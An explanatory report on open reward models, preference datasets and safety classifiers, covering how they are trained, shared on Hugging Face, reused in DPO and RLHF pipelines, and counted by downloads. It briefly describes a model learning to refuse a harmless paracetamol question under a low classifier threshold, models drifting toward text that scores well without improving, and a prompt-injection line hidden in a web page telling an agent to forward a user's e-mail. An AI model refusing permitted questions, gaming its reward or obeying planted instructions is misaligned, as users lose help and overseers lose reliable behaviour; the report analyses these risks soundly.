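# Open Reward Models, Safety Classifiers and Preference Datasets from Small Teams: Reuse, Quality and Risk

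## What are open alignment components, and who builds them?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. Developers then train it further to give useful answers and decline harmful requests, a stage called alignment. Few developers make everything they need for this stage, and many download parts that others have published. An open alignment component is a reusable part, free to download, that shapes or checks a model's behaviour. The main kinds are preference datasets, reward models and safety classifiers. Large companies and well-funded institutes publish many of them, as do small teams, which in this report means individuals, volunteer groups, academic groups and young startups.

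### A preference pair, a scored answer and a flagged input

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with a chosen answer and a rejected one, or with scores from which someone can make such pairs. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, describes the usual format in its documentation on *preference datasets*. One column holds the prompt with the answer an annotator preferred, and another holds the same prompt with the answer the annotator rejected. The documentation's example is a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness from the AI company Anthropic. In one record, a user asks how many bones are in the human body. The rejected answer says 206, while the chosen answer asks whether the user means the bones in the body or "the number of individual bones". Most readers would probably prefer the rejected answer. The record doesn't include the annotator's reasons, so training on it treats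 a mistake the same way as a considered choice.

A reward model scores an answer, and the score is meant to reflect how good people would find it. In an example from LxzGordon's *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B*, the prompt is a question about the output range of a sigmoid node, a neural network unit that maps any number into a fixed interval. The model gives 12.44 to the correct answer (between 0 and 1) and 2.33 to a wrong one (between −1 and 1).

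The size of a reward model's score means little by itself. The Chinese company Skywork publishes two reward models and runs both on the same arithmetic problem, in which Jane ends up with nine apples to share equally with her two siblings. The correct answer gives each of them three apples, while the incorrect one leaves Jane out and gives each sibling 4.5. Both models rank the correct answer first, but on very different scales. The smaller model scores the correct and incorrect answers at 13.69 and −9.19, and the larger one scores them at 0.56 and −8.5.

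A safety classifier labels text or images as acceptable or not. Given another prompt from the Anthropic data, "How can I make money with identity theft?", a classifier might return the label "harmful" with a probability of 0.97 (an invented figure). Whoever runs the classifier sets a threshold, say 0.5, and the surrounding software blocks any input scoring above it or sends it to a person. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful inputs but also flags more harmless ones. A prompt-injection detector is a safety classifier that looks for instructions planted in the text an AI agent reads, such as a line hidden in a web page that tells the agent to forward its user's e-mail.

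### How a reward model learns from pairs

Reward models are mostly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model answers prompts and training pushes it toward answers with high scores. The scores are based on human judgements. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLHF Workflow* that these judgements are usually comparisons because raters often struggle to give an answer an accurate absolute score and find it easier to choose between two.

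The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects comparisons to scores. Write r(chosen) and r(rejected) for the scores of the two answers. The model assumes that the probability of a person preferring the first is

P = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid of LxzGordon's example, and it turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all pairs in the dataset:

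loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose a reward model in training scores the chosen answer at 2 and the rejected one at 1. The difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the difference is −1, σ(−1) is about 0.27, and the loss rises to about 1.31. Each training step raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one, with a strength proportional to 1 − σ, which is about 0.73 for the wrongly ordered pair and 0.27 for the correctly ordered one. Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of about 0.693, the same as for a model that has learned nothing. Because the loss depends only on the difference, adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged, which is why Skywork's two models can give such different scores to a correct answer.

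*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) points out a weakness in this rule. A pair records which answer won but not by how much, so training treats a good answer that narrowly lost the same as a terrible one. Some datasets therefore contain ratings for several qualities, and a reward model can learn to predict each rating directly. LxzGordon's model combines the two approaches by first learning to predict five ratings (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) and then learning, with the Bradley–Terry loss, how much weight to give each.

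Almost everyone who builds a reward model starts with a base model, an existing model that already handles language, and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Dong and colleagues started with Llama 3, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They replaced its last layer, which normally produces probabilities for the next word, with one that produces a single number, then trained the model for one pass through their preference data. A copy of the project's instructions at ecosyste.ms' *rlhf-reward-modeling-quickstart* lists the requirement for a 7-billion-parameter model as four data-centre graphics cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each, which a university group can obtain.

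### Publishing on Hugging Face

Most open components sit on Hugging Face, a website that by its own count hosts over 2 million models and 1.5 million datasets. Publishing there takes minutes. Hugging Face's *Sharing* describes a process in which the uploader opens an account, creates and names a repository, makes it public or private, and drags the files in. No step checks the model's quality. The owner can be a person or an organisation, and according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the uploader can leave the licence field blank at first.

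The main source of information about an upload is its model card, a page that the publisher writes. Under Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a card should describe the model, its intended uses and limits, its training, its datasets and its test results. The site highly recommends a card but does not require one. Publishers can also name the base model and training datasets in fields on the card, which the site turns into links. Readers can use these links to trace what a model was built from, known as its lineage. For example, the card for *GRM-llama3.2-3B-sftreg*, from the personal account Ray2333, lists a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta and a preference dataset from another personal account, hendrydong. Some software fills in part of this record automatically, but it largely depends on what publishers choose to declare.

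### Personal accounts and the people behind them

Some of the best-known open reward models carry the name of a single user. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* and listed their September 2025 ranks on RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models by how often they score the better answer higher. All ten are built on base models from Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama family.

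| Rank | Account | Kind of account | Model | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | nicolinho | personal | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 27 |
| 4 | Skywork | company | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 27 |
| 6 | Skywork | company | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 27 |
| 11 | Skywork | company | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 8 |
| 12 | nicolinho | personal | QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 8 |
| 13 | LxzGordon | personal | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 8 |
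| 20 | Ray2333 | personal | GRM-Llama3-8B-rewardmodel-ft | 8 |
| 23 | Ray2333 | personal | GRM-Llama3.2-3B-rewardmodel-ft | 3 |
| 24 | RLHFlow | research group | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 8 |
| 40 | Ray2333 | personal | GRM-Gemma2-2B-rewardmodel-ft | 2 |

Six of the ten come from personal accounts. Each of the three accounts has published work in a research paper, so their owners are not hobbyists. nicolinho is Nicolai Dorka, of the University of Freiburg and the company Agile Loop. Dorka's models predict a spread of possible scores, so an answer that some people like and others dislike can show up as two peaks rather than a middling average. LxzGordon's model comes from *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024). Xingzhou Lou works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the co-authors include staff of the AI company Baichuan and a researcher at Tsinghua University.

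Ray2333's models implement a method from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024), whose first author, Rui Yang, was at the University of Illinois. A new scoring layer starts out random and can damage what the base model has already learned, so the method keeps the old text-writing layer and continues training it alongside the new one. With a 2-billion-parameter base model and 400,000 training pairs, this raised accuracy on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from 73.4% to 79.8%.

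"Hobbyist" describes only part of the field, and an account name is poor evidence of who did the work or how much of it they did. LxzGordon's model is built on a finished Skywork reward model, which is itself built on Meta's Llama, and it learns its five ratings from data by the chipmaker Nvidia. In a RewardBench table that Skywork published in October 2024, LxzGordon's model scores 92.9 and the Skywork model it started from scores 92.5. Lou and colleagues contributed a real method, but most of their model's score came from the Skywork model.

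Personal accounts also publish datasets, often by mixing existing ones. The account mlabonne combined seven preference datasets into orpo-dpo-mix-40k. According to the documentation of Oumi, a toolkit for training models, rules then filtered out stock phrases typical of ChatGPT-style models from the chosen answers.

### Volunteers, academic groups and startups

OpenAssistant is the clearest example of a volunteer project. The German non-profit LAION started it in 2022 (*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, 2026). *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 volunteers, with 461,292 quality ratings. Volunteers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages. Others ranked alternative replies to the same message, and the organisers merged their rankings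 into one, so that any two replies give a chosen and a rejected answer. Volunteers also marked messages for hate speech, sexual content or personal information, and labels like these can be used to train a safety classifier. Points and leaderboards rewarded good contributions, and a separate "Trollboard" ranked users by the complaints against them so that the few moderators knew whose contributions to check.

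Of the project's 66,497 conversations, 52,159 consist of an opening prompt with no reply, and the organisers counted only 10,968 as complete. A small number of very active users wrote a significant share of the text, so the preferences in it are less varied than a count of 13,500 people suggests.

Academic groups tend to publish under a project name. RLHFlow, the project of Dong and colleagues, released several reward models, along with training code and cleaned-up copies of other people's preference datasets. Five of its paper's ten authors were at the University of Illinois, and the other five were at the software company Salesforce. One of the Illinois authors, Tong Zhang, also co-wrote the paper behind Ray2333's models, so two seemingly unrelated entries in the table share a researcher. OpenBMB, a Chinese open-source group with roots at Tsinghua University, published the preference dataset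 UltraFeedback and a reward model, UltraRM.

Argilla, a startup that Hugging Face bought in 2024, then built on UltraFeedback. It made an open-source tool for labelling and correcting data, and also published its own datasets. UltraFeedback contains ratings rather than pairs of answers, so Argilla averaged each answer's ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following, and used the averages to label answers as chosen or rejected. Argilla later made two more versions, according to the notes to its collection *preference datasets for dpo*. In the first, it removed prompts that overlapped with a public test of truthfulness. In the second, it kept every rejected answer for each chosen one instead of picking one at random. These small changes affect what later models learn from the same ratings.

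### The large bodies

Large organisations supply much of what small teams build on. Meta's Llama is the base model for six of the ten reward models in the table. Nvidia publishes the rating dataset HelpSteer2 under a licence that allows reuse. Its *New Reward Model Helps Improve LLM Alignment with Human Preferences* reports that a 70-billion-parameter reward model the company trained only on this dataset scored 94.1% on RewardBench. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, runs RewardBench and publishes WildGuard, a safety classifier with accompanying data.

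Companies also build on small teams' work. Skywork assembled the roughly 80,000 preference pairs for its reward models entirely from public sources, including Nvidia, Ai2, the South Korean games company NCSOFT, Argilla and the open Magpie project. It picked the best Magpie examples by their scores from ArmoRM, RLHFlow's reward model. Skywork's models thus depend in part on a small group's model, and LxzGordon's model depends on Skywork's, so labels such as "community" and "corporate" describe only who uploaded a component last.

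### Two hobby reward models

Other uploads appear to be hobby projects, since their cards mention no paper, employer or university.

For the first, *HH-RLHF Reward Model*, sunnycloudhust fine-tuned a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with half a billion parameters, on 25,000 pairs of the Anthropic data. It scored the chosen answer higher in 52.43% of 16,080 other pairs, which sunnycloudhust describes as close to random. The training log is consistent with this, since average loss in the first pass was 0.6939, almost exactly the 0.693 of a model that gives both answers the same score. A plain Bradley–Terry model that Yang and colleagues trained as a baseline reached 68.8%, but it was four times as large and trained on 40,000 pairs from a different dataset.

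The model's input limit may explain part of the failure. The model reads at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the two texts in a pair are identical up to the final answer. If the conversation before that answer is longer than the limit, the model receives the same text twice and must return a tie, which counts as a miss in the accuracy figure. The card gives the token limit and the result, and it warns against relying on the model as the sole measure of quality or safety.

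For the second upload, *reward-model-from-scratch*, narinzar trained a small reward model on a single consumer graphics card and reports 100% accuracy on 289 pairs held back from training. A program, with no human judgement of the pairs, generated all 1,447 pairs in the dataset and labelled them by a fixed rule that prefers the longer and more polite answer. The model learned that rule, and because the held-back pairs follow it too, the test could not have revealed a problem with it. narinzar explains this on the model card and presents the model as a demonstration to which others can bring real preference data. A user who compared only the two uploads' accuracy figures would choose this model and would then be training a chatbot to be long-winded and polite.

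## How does a borrowed component enter a fine-tuning pipeline?

Developers usually begin alignment with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good example answers. The resulting model can answer questions, but it has not yet learned which of two decent answers people would prefer. Training for this takes tens or hundreds of thousands of judgements. Most open projects cannot afford to pay people for that many, so they get the judgements from downloaded datasets, reward models and classifiers.

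An invented example shows where they do so. A user asks, "How much paracetamol can I take for a headache?", and the starting model has only four possible answers. The numbers in the table are also invented.

| Answer | Content | Starting probability | Reward model's score | Classifier's probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The correct maximum dose, in two sentences | 40% | 1.5 | 0.05 |
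| B | The same dose, inside five paragraphs about headaches | 20% | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| C | No limit, because the tablets need no prescription | 10% | −2.0 | 0.85 |
| D | A refusal, with advice to see a doctor | 30% | 0.5 | 0.01 |

A pharmacist would probably choose A. The reward model prefers B, perhaps because its training data favoured long answers.

### Training on downloaded pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the simplest route, since it needs a preference dataset but no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define its loss for one pair as

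loss = −log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π_start(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_start(rejected)] ).

Here π(chosen) is the probability that the model in training gives the chosen answer, π_start(chosen) is that probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and σ is the same sigmoid as in the Bradley–Terry loss. Each ratio measures how much training has changed an answer's probability. The loss falls when the chosen answer's ratio rises relative to the rejected answer's. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, because a smaller shift in probability is enough to make the loss low.

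Suppose the downloaded dataset lists B as chosen and A as rejected. Before training, both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is 0.693. Later in training, the probability of B has risen from 20% to 30% and the probability of A has fallen from 40% to 30%. With β = 1, the two terms are 0.41 and −0.29, their difference is 0.69, and the loss has fallen to 0.41. As in reward-model training, wrongly ordered pairs get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause a model's output to degenerate.

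An annotator outside the new project, possibly a program, compared A with B earlier for another purpose. The answers may also come from other models, whereas DPO assumes that they come from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues suggest reducing this mismatch by first training the model to imitate the dataset's chosen answers. The borrowed choices then affect the model during both this first step and DPO.

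### Training against a downloaded reward model

In reinforcement learning, the downloaded reward model scores fresh answers from the model in training. Without a restraint, the model could drift toward odd text that happens to score well, so the usual objective includes a penalty:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_start).

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the model's answer and r is the reward model's score. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log [π(y) / π_start(y)] over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior becomes more different.

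The objective is maximized exactly when each answer's new probability is proportional to π_start(y) × exp(r(x, y) / β). The pharmacist's preference for A does not enter this formula. With β = 1, B rises from 20% to 51%, while A falls to 38%, D to 10% and C to almost zero. The average score rises from 1.05 to 1.90, with a divergence of 0.34. B reaches only 23% with β = 10, but more than 99.9% with β = 0.1.

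The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores. Reward models can rank responses the same way but score them on very different scales, as Skywork's two models did. A developer who swaps one for another without adjusting β therefore changes how strongly the reward influences training.

DPO comes from the same objective. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged its optimal solution to express the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, and the Bradley–Terry loss then becomes the DPO loss. In theory, DPO on a set of pairs has the same target as reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to those pairs. In practice, reinforcement learning trains on scores for the model's own new answers, while ordinary DPO uses only the answers in the dataset.

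*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for using reinforcement learning at Amazon. The pipeline trains a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages, the last of which uses Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a downloaded reward model about a thirteenth of that size. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), this family of reward models learned from 26 million curated pairs.

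This stage used 75,815 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Chang and colleagues scored every new answer with the reward model and did not train on the dataset's preference labels. On Arena-Hard v2, where a judge model compares answers with those of an older GPT-4, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing.

The training algorithm was GRPO, which *WildTrace* (2026) describes as widely used. It compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The four paracetamol answers average 0.625, so training would make A and B more likely, C less likely and D very slightly less likely.

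Chang and colleagues ran the reward-model stage last to limit the time in which the fine-tuned model could learn to score well without improving. They also lowered the positive scores of overlong answers. For example, a penalty of 1.2 would lower answer B's score to 1.3, below answer A's. They left out prompts with complicated instructions because the reward model could not reliably tell whether an answer had followed them.

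The Swiss project behind *Apertus* (2025) used another model from the same Skywork family, but scored the answers before training began. It converted each score into the share of ten answers from the starting model that scored no higher, so the scale of the original scores no longer mattered.

The project used the reward model for 380,537 prompts. For another 72,698 prompts on politically or morally controversial subjects, it used a general language model to judge answers against a written charter, because off-the-shelf reward models generally don't reflect the values of a particular population. Another general model had sorted the prompts into the two groups with 73% accuracy against human labels, so some controversial questions probably still reached the reward model.

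### Picking from several answers

Developers can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning. The starting model writes several answers, the reward model scores them, and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. In the example, it keeps B. The developer can show that answer to the user, which leaves the model unchanged, or use it as training data.

Dong and colleagues turned such selections into new preference pairs. In each of three rounds, they sampled at least eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, which here would give B over C. They then trained with DPO and sampled the next round's answers from the updated model. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic chat test that corrects for length, their model reached a 31.3% win rate, compared with 22.5% for ordinary DPO and 10.2% for the starting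 model.

They used a reward model because collecting human feedback on every round's answers was too expensive. They also suspected that a reward model works better on unfamiliar material than the model writing the answers does.

Keeping the best of n answers has a limited effect on the output. The divergence from the original model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.64 for four answers, 1.20 for eight and 1.84 for sixteen. Dong and colleagues note that the actual divergence is usually far lower.

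Some projects instead use a ranker such as PairRM, a model with only 0.4 billion parameters that reads two answers together and picks the better one. Four answers require six pairwise comparisons and eight require 28, whereas a reward model scores each answer once. Dong and colleagues cite a model that reached 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2 after being trained with PairRM's labels, so even a very small ranker can provide a useful signal.

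*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) went further and replaced the existing labels in UltraFeedback with PairRM's, so that one model judged both old and newly generated answers. It treated PairRM as the "ground-truth preference model" in place of costly human labels. This is reasonable for a controlled experiment, but it means that training treated whichever answer PairRM ranked higher as the better one.

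### Grading and filtering a dataset

The same scores can also be used to choose which existing preference pairs a new model is trained on. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) applied FsfairX, a reward model from Dong and colleagues, to five open preference datasets. In four of them, FsfairX's scores matched the recorded preference in only about 70–80% of pairs. The paper's filter dropped the pairs where the two did not match.

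Suppose a pharmacist had labelled A as chosen and B as rejected, but the reward model scores A a full point lower than B. The filter deletes the pair. This route differs from the others because the component overrides a person's judgement instead of supplying a missing one. The filter can't distinguish an annotator's mistake from the reward model's, so it deletes the pair in either case.

The filtering still seems to have helped overall. Djuhera and colleagues combined the reward scores with ratings of each prompt's quality, difficulty and subject. Their final mixture, UltraMix, had 190,000 pairs and was 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the five original datasets. A Llama model trained on UltraMix averaged 56.0 across 14 tests, compared with 54.0 when trained on TuluDPO.

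Djuhera and colleagues' first filtered mixture cut the share of information-seeking prompts from 48.6% in TuluDPO to 28.5%, and the resulting models followed instructions slightly less well than TuluDPO's. They then added back about 20,000 pairs, including some with weaker prompts. Filtering can therefore change what a dataset covers as well as how good it is, and they found that reward scores alone were not enough to build a good mixture.

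Chang and colleagues used their reward model to score the chosen and rejected answers in three public datasets before deciding which prompts to train on. When they trained a model on prompts from Nvidia's HelpSteer3, its reward rose slowly, and its scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. This happened even though HelpSteer3 had the widest average gap between chosen and rejected scores, 6.65 points, which might suggest that the reward model could judge it easily.

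### Safety classifiers before, during and after training

A safety classifier can filter training data in much the same way. With a threshold of 0.5, it would remove answer C from the paracetamol data and keep the others.

The classifier can also help set the reward. A developer might add three points to a refusal's score whenever the classifier flags the question as dangerous. Suppose it gives this question a 0.30 probability of being about self-harm. With a threshold of 0.5, the scores stay the same, but with a threshold of 0.25, the score of the refusal, D, rises from 0.5 to 3.5 and beats B's, so the model learns to refuse a question whose answer is printed on the packet.

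Once the model is in use, the classifier can screen questions before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. At the lower threshold, it would block the paracetamol question. The operator can undo this by changing the threshold or replacing the classifier, because the screening happens outside the model. It is harder to remove a tendency to refuse that the model learned in training.

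In several recent recipes, other models do some of this work. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a general Qwen model rewrote the descriptions in two collections of memes, and the project dropped the examples that the model flagged as unsafe. Djuhera and colleagues used a general Llama model to label their pairs for safety. Amazon's pipeline did not explicitly check final answers for harmful content before the last stage, which left that job to the Skywork reward model. Reward models and safety classifiers can both return a single number for a text, and the *Reward models* documentation for the serving software SGLang mentions reinforcement learning and content moderation as uses for the same group of models.

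### What leaves a trace, and what steers the choice

Borrowed components are usually easiest to trace in DPO, because model cards have a field for training datasets. But a dataset's name is not enough to tell whose preferences the model learned. *Apertus 1.5* names Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a dataset from Ai2, but the project used only the dataset's prompts. It generated new answers with 24 models, scored them with a large Qwen model and paired the best with the worst. Similarly, if someone has used PairRM to replace the labels in UltraFeedback, a card that lists only UltraFeedback does not reveal PairRM's role.

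Readers can tell that a reward model was used for reinforcement learning or for picking answers only if the publisher says so. A filter run once is the hardest to detect, because the pairs it removed are gone. The card of a model trained on UltraMix might list UltraMix but not FsfairX. Djuhera and colleagues published their scores, so a determined reader could trace that step, but many filters leave no such record. A classifier that screens a finished product leaves nothing in the model's files, although users may notice its refusals.

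Serving software, which runs models and returns their output, also influences which components people try. SGLang lists five reward models as examples of what it supports. Two are from Skywork, one is from the InternLM project, one is from the Qwen project, and one is from jason9693, apparently a personal account. Users have some assurance that a listed model will run, while one with an unusual scoring layer may need extra code, so listed models have an advantage unrelated to accuracy. Chang and colleagues used SGLang and a Skywork reward model, but Skywork's strong test results could explain that choice just as well.

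### How common the routes are

There is no reliable count of these routes, but it is fairly clear that learned preferences now account for a smaller part of the process, because rewards that a program can check, such as for a correct answer to a sum, need no reward model. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the typical open recipe of 2024 as supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with these checkable rewards. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning became the centre of recipes in 2025, and by 2026 developers were training many specialist models and merging them. In Amazon's pipeline, learned preferences drive one stage of eight.

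Two other developers made their own judges or labels. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) used DPO on Ai2's own Dolci data. In 125,000 of the preference pairs, the chosen answer always comes from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used a reward model built on Qwen3 and trained with Nvidia's own HelpSteer3 method.

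| Recipe | Date | Main source of preference judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | September 2025 | Downloaded Skywork reward model; a general model for controversial prompts |
| Olmo 3 | December 2025 | Own pairs, from a model-size rule and a GPT judge |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | March 2026 | Own reward model, built on Qwen3 |
| Rufus-Air | September 2026 | Downloaded Skywork reward model |
| Apertus 1.5 | October 2026 | General Qwen models as judges |

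Two of the five depend on a reward model downloaded from a company. None of the five runs DPO on another group's unmodified labels. The Swiss project moved from a dedicated reward model to general models within about a year, which suggests that small reward models now compete with general models that anyone can prompt as judges.

These are large, well-documented projects, so they are weak evidence of what small teams do. Djuhera and colleagues call the open DPO datasets essential building blocks for many open models, and direct reuse may well be more common in those models. Technical reports are also incomplete records. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) searched 13 reports on large open models for a set of common reinforcement-learning methods and found none of the methods in four of the reports. Picking from several answers and heavy filtering are probably the hardest practices to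 count, since Interconnects' *the state of post training 2025* describes both as poorly studied.

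## How widely are these components used, and what is built on them?

Developers rarely say which reward model or preference dataset they used, so most estimates of reuse rely on indirect evidence. Download counts show how often people or programs fetch a component. Links on model cards show some of what others built from it, and research papers include a few of the links that the cards omit.

### Downloads of reward models and safety classifiers

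In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 reward models and preference-trained chat models for social bias. On 27 July 2026, they also recorded Hugging Face's 30-day download counts for the five reward models they studied most closely.

| Model | Publisher | Parameters (billions) | RewardBench score | Downloads in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Skywork | 8 | 92.8 | 77,305 |
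| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | RLHFlow | 8 | 90.5 | 42,101 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | InternLM | 7 | 87.6 | 634 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | OpenBMB | 7 | 83.2 | 437 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | INF Tech | 70 | 95.0 | 84 |

The two most downloaded models account for 99% of the 120,561 downloads. INF-ORM has the highest RewardBench score of the five but the fewest downloads. The other four rank in the same order by downloads as by score.

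Size probably explains much of INF-ORM's position. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 gigabytes of memory just to load, compared with 16 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter one. But size doesn't explain why ArmoRM has 66 times as many downloads as InternLM2's reward model, which is slightly smaller and scores only three points lower. Part of the reason may be that when a popular script or dataset names a reward model, people who copy the recipe download the same one.

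ArmoRM comes from an academic group, so a small team's component can be among the most used. There is less evidence that components from personal accounts are widely used. Ghazaryan and Dönmez's 27 models include one from such an account, Ray2333's GRM-Gemma2-2B-sftreg. They report that Skywork's 8B model and ArmoRM had the most downloads of the dedicated reward models in this group, so Ray2333's model had fewer than 42,101 downloads. The models they name do not include the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which Amazon used in Rufus-Air, so the table may not show the most popular reward models on the whole site.

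Ranking by citations gives a different order. InternLM2's technical report has 417, ArmoRM's paper has 400 and Skywork's has 318. But InternLM2's report covers a family of language models, and many who cite it may never have used the reward model.

Safety classifiers can be used far more widely. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models. The most downloaded was Falconsai/nsfw_image_detection, which detects sexually explicit images.

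Download counts are probably a poorer guide to the use of preference datasets, because users often clean a dataset, mix it with others and publish the result under a new name, as RLHFlow and mlabonne did. Downloads of the mixture are not included in the original dataset's count.

### What a download count measures

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site's servers count model downloads by requests for certain designated files, because counting every file in a repository could count one user many times. For datasets, Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* says that all files fetched by one internet address within five minutes count as one download. A student who loads a dataset in the morning and again after lunch therefore adds two downloads, while two students who start at the same moment from a shared university address add only one. Because the rules differ, model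 and dataset counts are not directly comparable.

Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* says that public download counts are "not deduplicated by user", and that publishers need a paid add-on to see unique downloaders. An answer in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing* says that the count does not increase when a program fetches only a model's weights and skips the file designated for counting downloads. In another thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user who saved daily snapshots found that some all-time totals had fallen. These forum reports are informal, but they are a reason not to read much into small differences in download counts.

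If one team trains on 64 machines and each machine downloads a reward model from the site at the start of every run, ten runs could add 640 downloads. Another team that downloads the same model once, keeps it on its own disk and scores ten million answers with it over a year adds one download.

*The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, describes how Hugging Face's download counts can understate or overstate use. One download can serve a large private deployment, cloud companies may keep their own copies, and some users get models from other sites, such as ModelScope. Bots, automated software tests and repeated fetches inflate the counts, especially for small models. *The ATOM Report* still finds that other available usage data correlate strongly with Hugging Face's counts. That evidence concerns language models in general, and the correlation may differ for reward models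 because developers often run them inside training jobs that nobody outside the team sees.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025 to correct for some of this. It counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which left 851,000 models and 97.6% of all downloads. Old models still had suspiciously high counts, partly because of automated software. For example, tests of the serving program vLLM keep downloading a small 2022 model from Meta that few people use. Many of the paper's results therefore count only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

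That filter would remove every download in the table above, because all five reward models date from 2024. It seems too strict for reward models, which developers keep using after the year of their release. Djuhera and colleagues filtered their data in 2025 with a reward model from 2024, and Amazon's 2026 pipeline used one from 2025. But some of the table's 120,561 downloads are surely automatic.

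The filter also affects the rankings of classifiers. The explicit-image detector is not among the ten most downloaded models in Longpre and colleagues' filtered all-time ranking, probably because servers keep reloading it years after its release. Some of those servers may well be screening real users' pictures, so the raw count has some value, but it reflects how often software starts up more than how many organisations chose the classifier.

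In *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?*, Pepe, Nardone and colleagues (2024) compared models' download counts with their use in public GitHub projects. They found 17,365 projects that load a Hugging Face model by name. The rank correlation between a model's downloads and the number of projects using it was 0.40, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They missed projects that choose the model's name while running, so the true correlation could be higher or lower. With a correlation of about this size, the hundredfold gap in downloads between ArmoRM and Eurus-RM probably reflects a real difference in use, but the gap between Eurus-RM's 437 and InternLM2's 634 could easily be noise.

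Most models have very few downloads. Among the 159,132 models that Pepe and colleagues examined, the median number of downloads was zero, and three-quarters had five or fewer. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) found that 97,940 of 2.94 million models, or 3.3%, had more than 100 downloads. INF-ORM, with 84 downloads, would have fallen just short of that threshold.

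### Family trees of models

Laufer and colleagues studied reuse by building family trees of models from the base-model links that publishers declare. These links can also record whether the publisher fine-tuned the parent model, merged it with others, added a small set of extra weights (an adapter), or compressed it to run on smaller hardware (quantization).

The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, contains the original model and 146 descendants across five generations. The original has 18 direct children, five of them fine-tuned versions and 13 compressed copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned versions, have descendants of their own.

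Laufer and colleagues compared the words in the models' metadata and found that related models resemble each other more than unrelated ones do. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, which suggests that publishers tend to make the same kinds of changes. Fine-tuned models tend to have more permissive licences than their parents, sometimes against the parent's terms. They also tend to support only English where the parent supported many languages, and their model cards tend to be shorter and rely more on templates. These results concern how publishers describe their models and don't show whether the models behave alike.

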